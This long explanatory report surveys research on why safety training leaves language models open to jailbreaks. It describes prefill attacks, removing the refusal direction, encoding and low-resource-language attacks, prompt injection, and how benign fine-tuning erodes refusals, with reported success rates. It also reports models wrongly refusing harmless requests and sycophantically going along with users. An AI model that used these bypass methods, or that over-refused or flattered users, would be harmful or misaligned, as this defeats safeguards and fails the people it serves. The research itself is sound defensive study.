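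### Training again from the same seed

To test whether the seed determines a model's weak points, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with the same initial weights and the same order of data. By the end of these reruns, the weights were about 94 percent as far apart as those of runs with different seeds. Such runs diverge because graphics processors do not always add long lists of numbers in the same order, and rounding then makes the totals differ slightly. In a separate short test, the weights of such runs differed by a few parts in a million after the first step and by about 2 percent after 100 steps.

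Jailbreak profiles differed almost as much between runs with the same seed, which correlated at 0.844, as between runs with different seeds, which correlated at 0.814. Models that shared a single run correlated at 0.985. Two further runs each shared either the initial weights or the data order, but not both, with an earlier run. Both kinds of pair correlated at 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a similar pattern in how well small models predict text. The standard deviation between runs was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark scores also varied considerably with a fixed data order.

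Recreating a model's particular weaknesses would therefore require the weights themselves, not just the data, code and seed. The evidence comes from reruns of one recipe at one model size, because each rerun took about four days on eight processors.

Training runs differ partly in how strongly each prompt activates refusal. For each model, Chang and colleagues found the direction in its activations that best separated harmful from harmless instructions, and measured how far along it each prompt fell. They edited one model's activations so that every prompt fell as far along this direction as it did in a model from another run. The edit closed about half the gap between the correlation for models from different runs and the correlation for models from the same run. Giving the same values to the wrong prompts made the two models' profiles less similar. So the runs seem to differ partly in which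 prompts activate refusal most strongly, but the other half of the gap remains unexplained.

### What a single checkpoint can support

A developer who deploys the same checkpoint they tested has tested the right model. Chance differences between training runs become a problem when the developer uses the result to draw conclusions about the training data, an attack's general strength, or the next model trained the same way.

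Rankings of attacks are especially sensitive to chance. The best of the 91 templates on one model remained the best in 67 percent of pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27 percent after a new pretraining run. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so some changes at the top were likely anyway. Even when one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 25.3 percent of the time on a model from a different run of the same recipe, compared with 2.2 percent on a model from the same run.

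Comparisons of data are unreliable for the same reason. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of recipes by which broke less often, using one model from each, and checked the results against the averages of all six models per recipe. The single models gave the wrong order in 23.4 percent of all comparisons and in 14.8 percent of those where the averages were at least 2 points apart. Magnusson and colleagues used the same kind of score for general ability, and found that comparing models with 150 million weights gave the 
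right order for models with a billion weights about 80 percent of the time. Choosing the safer recipe from one full-sized model of each is therefore about as error-prone as choosing the more capable recipe from much smaller models.

More runs reduce the error in a predictable way. If a recipe has n pretraining runs, each with m post-training seeds, the standard error of its average is

√(R² / n + P² / (n × m)),

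where R is the standard deviation between pretraining runs, about 2.7 points, and P is the standard deviation between post-training seeds, about 2.1. One model gives an error of about 3.4 points and three runs with one seed each give about 2.0. Post-training a single run four times is far cheaper than pretraining again, but only reduces the error to 2.9. An error of 1 point would take about 12 pretraining runs.

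The difference between two single models has a larger error than either model alone, about 3.4 × √2, or 4.9 points. Maini and colleagues found a rise in compliance of nearly the same size, five points, after pretraining on only the safest text, although their models and test were different. The much larger fall after they added safety text is harder to attribute to chance. Lu and colleagues branched their models from a shared checkpoint, which removes most of this noise but makes the result depend on how typical that checkpoint is.

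### How far the result extends

Two of the study's authors labelled 400 responses without seeing the verdicts of the judge, WildGuard. It had counted nearly twice as many non-refusals as they did, though it missed very few of the real ones. Models from the same run give nearly identical answers, so the judge could repeat a mistake on both and inflate their correlation. To test for this, the same two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models. Their labels gave a correlation 0.156 higher for a shared run than for different runs, before any correction for noise, while the judge's labels gave a difference of 0.203. The interval for the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

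All the models were small and came from one family. The gap between models that shared a training run and models that shared only a recipe was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. These results don't establish what happens at the size of a commercial model, and repeating the experiment at that size would take a great deal of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each of ten runs with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 processor-hours.

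The result also depends on keeping the safety training fixed. When the team replaced the safety examples in SFT with the same number from other public datasets, the gap between runs was almost unchanged, at 0.178. But in this test, the choice of safety data affected which jailbreaks worked more than chance differences in pretraining did. Models from the same pretraining run with different safety data correlated at only 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs with the same safety data. Nearly all of the drop came from prompts in WildJailbreak, whose training examples were among those the team had removed. The new data also reduced the average non-refusal rate on the main recipe from 0.49 to 0.25 by the judge's count.

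## How safety training produces refusals and where it leaves gaps

Chang and colleagues found that the choice of safety data strongly affects which jailbreaks work. Like any other training text, safety examples make some continuations more probable and others less. The model's response to requests unlike the examples depends on how it generalises.

### How training makes refusal more probable

In SFT, a safety example pairs a harmful request x with a refusal r. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

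−Σ log p(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁),

where rₜ is the token at position t of the refusal and the sum runs over all positions. If the model gives the refusal's first token a probability of 0.05, the loss at that position is about 3.0. If it gives a later token a probability of 0.9, the loss there is only about 0.1.

DPO compares the refusal with a harmful answer h to the same request. Its loss is

−log σ(β × [log(p(r | x) / p₀(r | x)) − log(p(h | x) / p₀(h | x))]),

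where p₀ is the model before DPO, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss falls when the refusal gains on the harmful answer, even if both become less probable. If the log probability of the refusal drops by 1 and that of the harmful answer drops by 3, the gap grows by 2 and the loss improves. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may or may not be safe. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, showed that the two probabilities tend to move together when they depend on the weights in similar ways.

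Neither method deletes what the model learned in pretraining. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning also mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, so a suitable prompt can bring back harmful ones. The argument relies on research on reasoning, but it fits the finding by O'Brien and colleagues that circuit breaking was easy to undo.

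### Competition between helpfulness and refusal

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict.

The researchers tested the idea on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. One jailbreak told the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase that a refusal would rarely follow. GPT-4 complied with 22 percent of the requests, compared with 6 percent when the phrase was a neutral greeting and 3 percent with no jailbreak. Another jailbreak set style rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4 complied with 25 percent of the requests under those rules and with none when the researchers reversed them. The differences from the neutral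 greeting and the reversed rules are only five and eight requests, but both are in the predicted direction.

The proposed explanation is that instruction training leads the model to obey the harmless part of the prompt, and its pretraining then makes a sudden refusal unlikely. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would have the same problem, because safety training commonly includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model. They had no access to GPT-4's weights or training data, so they could test this only indirectly.

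Li, Si and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*. They studied two small models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek R1. The models gave harmful answers to 33 and 45 percent of the requests in one benchmark. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt reduced these rates to 17 and 23 percent, but it also lowered both models' accuracy on mathematics problems by 11 points. The team then removed neurons (small units of the network) that were important for reasoning but not for safety examples. This made harmful answers much rarer, while removing a random fifth of the neurons had little effect.

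This suggests that reasoning was suppressing a refusal mechanism that still existed. However, the random removal did not spare the neurons that mattered for safety, so the two interventions differed in more than their effect on reasoning. A model that reasons badly may also be less able to write a harmful answer. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) lists competition as one of five hypotheses for why compliance varies by subject, but tests none of them. The others include sensitivity to particular words and to a user's claimed job.

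### Languages and formats missing from the safety data

The other reason Wei and colleagues proposed is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. When they rewrote requests in a standard computer encoding, GPT-4 complied with 34 percent of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 38 percent. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable, complying with only 3 percent, mostly because it could not read the encoded requests.

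Claude v1.3 also showed how narrow the benefit of targeted training can be. It refused every request made through role-play jailbreaks, probably because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. But at least one other jailbreak method worked on each of the 32 requests.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests into 17 other languages and tried them on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to refuse about 8 percent of the time in languages with the most training data, such as English and Spanish, and over 70 percent of the time in those with less. It refused none of the requests in Yoruba. Writing a language in an unfamiliar script also had a strong effect, but the direction varied. Doing so with Korean raised Llama's non-refusal rate to 99 percent, while doing so with Yoruba reduced the rate to zero on the other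 two models.

These figures probably overstate the danger. The team excluded incoherent answers but counted any other answer as a success unless the judge, WildGuard, classed it as a refusal, so answers that were no use to an attacker could still count. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used different prompts and a different judge, and reported attack success rates for Llama 3.1's instruct model of 1.6 percent in English and 4.3 percent across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The gap between languages remains, but rates this low would matter much less in practice. Safety training in 43 languages also reduced attack success in 16 others, so refusal generalises to some extent.

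Missing safety data may only partly explain why models are less safe in some languages than in others. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in 10 languages. It found that mistranslated prompts explained little of the gap and concluded that the gap had several connected causes. Refusals can also depend on the form of the answer, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse less when they must answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter.

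### Safety training that affects mainly the first few tokens

Even for requests that closely resemble the safety examples, training may change only the start of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this shallow safety alignment. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared a base model with its safety-trained version at each position in the answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

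D = Σ p_trained(v) × log[p_trained(v) / p_base(v)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the base model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the trained model reverses these, D is about 1.76. If training changes 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5 each, D is only about 0.02.

For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. The team also showed that changing the opening is enough to pass an ordinary safety test, because pretraining has already taught the model how a refusal continues. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of requests, but to as little as 2.1 percent when the researchers started its answers with a short refusal phrase.

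The same shortcut fails if something other than the model determines how the answer begins. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the success rate of attacks on the trained models rose from near zero to over 50 percent. Most chat windows don't let a user write the start of the answer, but anyone running a model on their own computer can. An optimised jailbreak can have a similar effect through the prompt, since methods such as GCG usually search for text that makes an agreeable opening more probable.

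Qi and colleagues suggested that the training data was responsible. People rarely write examples in which an assistant starts to help with something harmful and then stops. Reinforcement learning does not supply these examples either, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offered another explanation, based on the size of the training updates. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so training has less to correct. They proved that if the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient (the change in its probabilities for a small change in the weights) is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. For example, if the probability is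 above 0.98, the gradient is smaller than 0.2C.

In the models they measured, however, later tokens had probabilities of only around 0.5, so the limit is about C, which is too loose to explain anything. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because in SFT the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 minus its probability. A refusal token at 0.5 therefore gets about half the push of one at 0.05. Lyu and colleagues also found that inserting a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal could turn the rest of the answer harmful, so a long refusal at the start does not guarantee a safe ending.

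Researchers later found the same pattern in newer models. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured a divergence of about 1.8 near the start of Llama 3.1's answers and 0.5 further on. To test whether this mattered, they penalised, at every position, tokens that the base model favoured more than the trained model did. The success rate of an attack that supplied four tokens fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent.

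Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusals from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer, but its refusal rate fell below 25 percent at 100 tokens. The team searched for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so it would have missed a model that stopped giving the harmful answer without using one. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found the weakness in all the major model families they tested, and larger models were generally no more resistant.

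How far into a response the effects of safety training extend depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the preference pairs in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, the paper's measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess each conversation before answering, and most of the change from training appeared in the assessment.

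### Refusal as a direction in the activations

Qi and colleagues examined a model's output. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the cause inside the model. In 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, they calculated

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests.

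Removing each activation's component along r stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. Adding r made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because exercise might be dangerous.

They also examined an optimised jailbreak, but tested only one string on one small Qwen model. The added text reduced the activation along r to about the level of a harmless request, apparently because it drew the model's attention away from the harmful request. They cautioned that r might represent something like danger, which in turn leads the model to refuse.

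In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, of requests with missing information, and of tasks the model cannot do. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had almost the same effect on how often a model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

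By contrast, removing the safety direction almost stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, but they still declined 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. The original finding therefore holds fairly well for safety refusals, but one direction does not account for every kind of refusal.

A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. In Ifebi and colleagues' account, a model refuses when r · h exceeds a threshold τ, where h is the activation for the request and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. In languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Turkish and Hindi, linear probes still separated harmful from harmless requests well, but r · h for harmful requests often fell below τ. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes did little better than chance in the later layers, so the failure seems to start earlier.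 As in the pretraining studies, accurate probes do not prove that the model uses the information they detect.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between recognition and behaviour partway through harmful answers. They inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A probe reading the activations there identified harmful conversations with over 99.5 percent accuracy, even in models that would have continued the answer.

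A jailbreak that prevents refusal does not always get useful help. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment in which the model refused at almost the same rate under two conditions, 23.6 and 23.7 percent, but gave harmful help in 50.5 percent of cases under one and 65.8 percent under the other.

### Obeying documents and agreeing with users

Training a model to follow instructions also makes prompt injection possible. If a user asks for a translation of a letter that ends with "Please reply in French," the model should translate that sentence, but instruction training has made it more likely to obey such sentences. Markers in the input show where each turn begins, but the model has to learn from examples that an instruction inside a document has no authority. If few examples contain such instructions, training does little to discourage the model from following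 them.

In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, 100 poisoned preference pairs were enough to make injections succeed much more often. But the poisoning was deliberate, so the result does not measure how much ordinary instruction training contributes to the problem. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 show that the problem persists in more recent models, though those results can't identify the cause either. Defences include training on documents that contain instructions the model should ignore.

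Preference training can create a similar weakness towards the user. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one agrees with the user and raters choose it 60 percent of the time. DPO has no way of telling that the raters were responding to agreement. Its loss is lowest when the odds of the agreeable answer over the other have risen by a factor of

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, a common choice, that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Real training stops well short of this, but the formula shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. A user who insists that a request is acceptable may then get help they would not get by asking neutrally.

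*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested whether reducing sycophancy, or excessive agreement, also makes a model safer, using the same harmful requests with and without a sentence urging the model to comply. It concluded that lower sycophancy does not by itself show that a model is safer. The study did not separately measure whether models recognised the requests as harmful, so it could not determine whether they knowingly complied to please the user. Learned agreement is a plausible cause of some jailbreaks, but the evidence for it is weaker than for shallow training or the refusal direction.

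### Accidental cues from separate datasets

Developers sometimes add examples that teach a model to disagree, and these can have side effects. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers released all its post-training data. One dataset contained about 250 questions with false premises, such as the question of when James Watt invented the airplane, and answers that corrected them. The trained model also denied a true premise, that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, because it had learned to associate the form of the question with a denial.

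Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training because developers assemble the data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. If a chunk has a distinctive format or vocabulary, the model may learn to treat that feature as a cue for the behaviour.

They built an automated search called SURF to find such failures. It starts with short descriptions of prompts, such as "uses formal language" or "asks about history". A language model combines up to five of these into a realistic prompt, the model under test answers it, and a judge scores the answer from 0 to 100 for a chosen kind of failure. The next round favours descriptions that appeared in the highest-scoring prompts. The table shows the percentage of each model's 75 final results that the judge counted as failures.

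| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Analysis that ignored the user's needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
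| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

SURF selects the worst prompts it can find, so these scores don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. A score of 100 means the search found plenty of harmless requests that the model refused. Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused a routine programming task that mentioned invoices and vouchers. Most prompts still caused failures fairly often after rephrasing, so the failures did not depend only on exact wording. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts to the Claude models greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

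A second tool, TURF, traces a failure to the training data. It finds the 1,000 training answers most similar to the faulty one and counts the features their prompts share. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unwanted code. Of the 1,000 most similar training answers, 831 followed prompts written in elaborate language. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses were in a single coding dataset.

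Such matches show only a correlation, so the team retrained models with different mixtures of data. Removing some of the false-premise questions, or adding similar questions with true premises, made the model less likely to deny true facts. This is good evidence that the training data caused that failure, though the team did not repeat the test for most of the other failures.

Some failures were wrongful refusals, and in others the model went along with a task when it should have done something else. Gemini 3, for instance, continued with a code analysis and ignored signs of distress in the user's comments. None of the five searches looked for compliance with harmful requests. Murray and colleagues did not study attackers, though they mention that others could use SURF to find jailbreaks. If a model has partly learned to refuse in response to words such as "invoice", it might comply with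 a harmful request that lacks the usual cues, but the study did not test this.

In the examples the team tracked across Tülu 3's checkpoints, the learned cues also generally persisted through DPO and reinforcement learning, which strengthened some and weakened others in ways the team could not predict. Versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights all learned the same cues from the same SFT data, although the smallest followed them most consistently.

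## How further fine-tuning weakens refusal

The accidental cues that Tülu 3 learned mostly survived its developers' later training stages, but refusal is less durable when a customer continues the training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat on popular instruction datasets that contained nothing harmful, and both models then answered more harmful requests. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (Stanford HAI, 2024), the team's summary, adds that refusal weakened less than it did after training on harmful examples. A provider that screens customers' data for harmful content would find nothing to remove from such datasets.

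Fraser and colleagues later tested how repeatable the effect is. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, using versions without safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and tested every checkpoint on 440 plainly worded unsafe instructions. Compliance rose substantially in every case, but the amount varied. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model carried out 73 to 82 percent of the instructions depending on the seed, although random sampling of the answers explains part of that spread. A nine-point difference between two fine-tuning methods, each run once, could therefore be due to chance. They describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the base versions,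 so it is unclear how much safety training the models had before fine-tuning.

### How far training moves the model

The damage depends heavily on how fine-tuning changes the weights. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca and again tested it with plain harmful requests. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, which has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

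| Further training | Harmful answers (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 65.3 |

Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. A version trained on about 10,000 more refusals gave no harmful answers at first, but after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it gave harmful answers to 59.6 percent of requests.

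The Llama model's general knowledge score fell by almost 14 points after 100 examples and nearly to the level of guessing after 5,000, although Guo and colleagues describe the damage to other abilities as comparatively mild. A developer would probably notice this damage and discard the model. The result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is harder to dismiss because its rate of harmful answers rose from 7.3 to 63.6 percent after 100 examples, while its general knowledge score fell by less than 5 points.

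Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that the safety loss often comes from poor optimisation settings rather than an unavoidable conflict between safety and new skills. Better settings reduced unsafe responses to adversarial prompts from 16 to about 5 percent. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) similarly found that larger training steps made models more harmful, until the effect levelled off. But gentler training may only delay the problem. With LoRA, the Llama model was slightly safer after 100 examples and much less safe after 5,000, even though it kept most of its general knowledge.

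### Which harmless data does the most damage

To test whether the loss comes from new content or from training itself, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the questions in both datasets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was far less harmful than the versions trained on the original answers. With Dolly's questions, it was safer after one pass than before fine-tuning, but slightly less safe by the end. This is likely because the model already assigned its own answers high probability, so training had little to change.

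Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, examined a different relationship, the similarity between the new data and the earlier safety data. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the team built its own assistants from the base versions of Llama 2. Let f(z) be a model's activation at the end of example z. The similarity of a safety example z′ to a task is the average, over all the task's examples z, of

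f(z) · f(z′) / (|f(z)| × |f(z′)|).

The team selected 5,000 of about 7,700 safety examples, choosing those most similar to a task, those least similar, or a random set. They trained an assistant on each selection and then fine-tuned it on the task. The two tasks were Alpaca and SAMSum, which involves summarising conversations. The table gives the percentage of plain harmful requests that the assistant answered unsafely after fine-tuning.

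| Model and task | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| 7 billion weights, SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| 13 billion weights, Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
| 13 billion weights, SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

Models trained on the least similar data were safer in every comparison than those trained on the most similar data, by up to 10.33 percentage points. In the larger models, most of that gap may have existed before fine-tuning, when those trained on the most similar data averaged 16.7 percent unsafe answers, compared with 10.3 percent for those trained on the least similar. The smaller model had the same 10.33-point gap when the team mixed some safety examples into Alpaca. This is better evidence because both versions had started at about 7 percent unsafe answers.

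The selections also overlap. Any two sets of 5,000 from a pool of 7,700 share at least 2,300 examples, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. But when the team used only 1,000 safety examples with Alpaca, the smaller model did worst with the random selection, at 56.3 percent, against 48.3 for the most similar and 45.3 for the least similar. Similarity can't explain why the random selection did worst, so differences of several points may be noise. Using all the safety examples worked better than any selection of 5,000, so a developer who has to choose between using more safety data and using safety data that is less similar should probably use more.

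Hsiung and colleagues found that fine-tuning on text similar to the safety training data weakens refusals, and they suggest this happens because refusals learned from a narrow range of text overfit to it. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on answers similar to what the model would have written anyway helps preserve refusals. The two results are compatible because such answers need not resemble the safety training examples.

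### Whether jailbreaks also become more effective

Nearly all of these figures are for plain requests. A model that has stopped refusing plain requests will also do worse on a jailbreak test, even if the jailbreaks are no more effective than before.

Suppose a model answers 5 of 100 harmful requests without a jailbreak and 20 with one. After fine-tuning, it answers 30 without the jailbreak and 40 with it. If the jailbreak never turns an answer into a refusal, it overcame 15 of 95 refusals (16 percent) before fine-tuning and 10 of 70 (14 percent) after. The attack success rate doubled from 20 to 40 percent, but the jailbreak became no better at overcoming refusals.

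In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026) measured jailbreaks directly, but their success rates count all requests and so don't separate the two effects. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each of six datasets, stopping each run at the same training loss. They then attacked the models with GCG and two other automatic prompt searches, AutoPrompt and PEZ.

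| Fine-tuning data | Average attack success (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0 | +1.2 |
| Alpaca | 20.4 | +1.6 |
| Legal | 21.7 | +2.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7 | +2.9 |
| First harmful dataset | 42.5 | +23.7 |
| Second harmful dataset | 61.7 | +42.9 |

The rise in attack success after fine-tuning on ordinary data is small enough to be chance. The success rates for individual attacks are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests that each attack was tested on 80 prompts. If so, the largest rise on a single attack after fine-tuning on an ordinary dataset, 5 points, is four prompts. The models' general-knowledge scores also stayed within about 0.1 points of the original. This light fine-tuning did far less damage than the full fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' experiment, although the two studies used different tests.

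Pandey and colleagues also measured how features of the datasets correlated with attack success. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are opposite. Attack success was higher after training on datasets with longer answers (0.714), more toxic prompts (0.708), more toxic answers (0.701) and more varied vocabulary in the prompts (0.613). It was lower if the prompts had a more positive tone (−0.664) or the answers had more varied vocabulary (−0.714). Similarity in meaning between prompts and answers had almost no correlation with attack success (0.038).

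With only six datasets, these correlations are weak evidence about harmless data. The two harmful datasets had by far the highest attack success, so any feature they share will appear to matter. The reported p-values are also too small. The correlation of 0.714 has a reported p-value of 0.0009, which matches the standard formula for 18 independent observations, one for each combination of six datasets and three attacks. With six observations, the p-value would be about 0.11. Text length and vocabulary variety may not even be separate features, since longer texts repeat more words and so score lower on the usual measure of variety.

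The team then used causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a feature into an indirect part that works through some intermediate change and a direct part that does not:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect.

The intermediate change here was the drift in the model's activations between checkpoints. Prompt toxicity had a total effect of 0.88, with 0.06 direct and 0.82 indirect, through this drift. Only the indirect effect was statistically significant, which fits the idea that toxic prompts weaken the model by changing its internal representations. The paper also describes toxic answers as having a direct effect, of 0.84, but its p-value is 0.59, and none of the direct effects was significant.

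A causal reading also requires that nothing else about the datasets affects both the drift and attack success. That is unlikely for six datasets that differ in subject, size and source. A stronger test would be to rewrite one dataset to change a single feature, such as answer length, and compare models fine-tuned on each version.

### The training objective and the KL penalty

A developer who cannot change the data can change the training objective. In *Objective Matters* (2026), Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues compared six objectives on the same tasks, using LoRA for all of them. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and four other small models on up to 800,000 tokens and tested them with five ready-made jailbreak prompts, including role play and translation.

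One objective adds a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from a frozen copy of itself. The loss becomes

loss = task loss + λ × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Qi and colleagues used, here between the model in training and the frozen copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper prints a minus sign before the penalty, which would reward the model for moving away.) D stays close to zero when probabilities shift slightly and is large when they reverse, so the penalty permits small adjustments but strongly discourages turning a likely refusal into an unlikely one. But if it applies only to the training prompts, and these are all mathematics problems, it protects refusals of harmful requests only indirectly.

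Another objective, ORPO, adds a comparison between a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to ordinary SFT:

loss = SFT loss on y⁺ − λ × log σ(log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)).

The first term keeps the preferred answer probable, which DPO does not guarantee. The other objectives were SFT, DPO, training with tags that mark safe and unsafe behaviour, and training with inoculation prompts. Inoculation prompts are instructions to show an unwanted behaviour, added during training so that the model does not show it when not instructed to.

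After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, attack success rates hardly differed between training objectives. After 200,000 or more, Vennemeyer and colleagues report that models trained with SFT and DPO were the most vulnerable, those trained with ORPO were the most resistant, and the KL penalty slowed the rise in attack success. This pattern was clearest with mathematics training and a jailbreak that asks the model to play an unrestricted character.

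The paper's averages over all budgets and attacks give some support to ORPO's advantage, at least for mathematics, but little to the KL penalty's. After mathematics training, attack success averaged 6.8 percent for ORPO, 8.5 for SFT, 9.1 for DPO and 11.5 for the KL penalty, the highest of the six objectives. It's hard to see how attack success under the KL penalty could start level with the others, rise more slowly and still have the highest average. On the other three datasets, all six objectives averaged between 10.8 and 12.4 percent, with margins of error of nearly 2 points.

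After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the ORPO model had a slightly lower attack success rate than the model trained with inoculation prompts (8.7 percent versus 9.3 percent), but it solved fewer of the problems (60.0 percent versus 73.5 percent). The training data differed as well as the objective, because ORPO and DPO used pairs of safe and unsafe answers and plain SFT did not. The pairs alone can't explain ORPO's result, though, since DPO used them too and did worse.

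### Reasoning training and updates during use

Training for reasoning usually teaches a model to write a long worked solution before its answer. OpenThinker-7B is the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on examples of such solutions. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li and colleagues found that OpenThinker-7B gave harmful answers to 43 percent of the plain requests in one benchmark and 28 percent in another. Guo and colleagues had measured 7.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but with different requests and a different judge.

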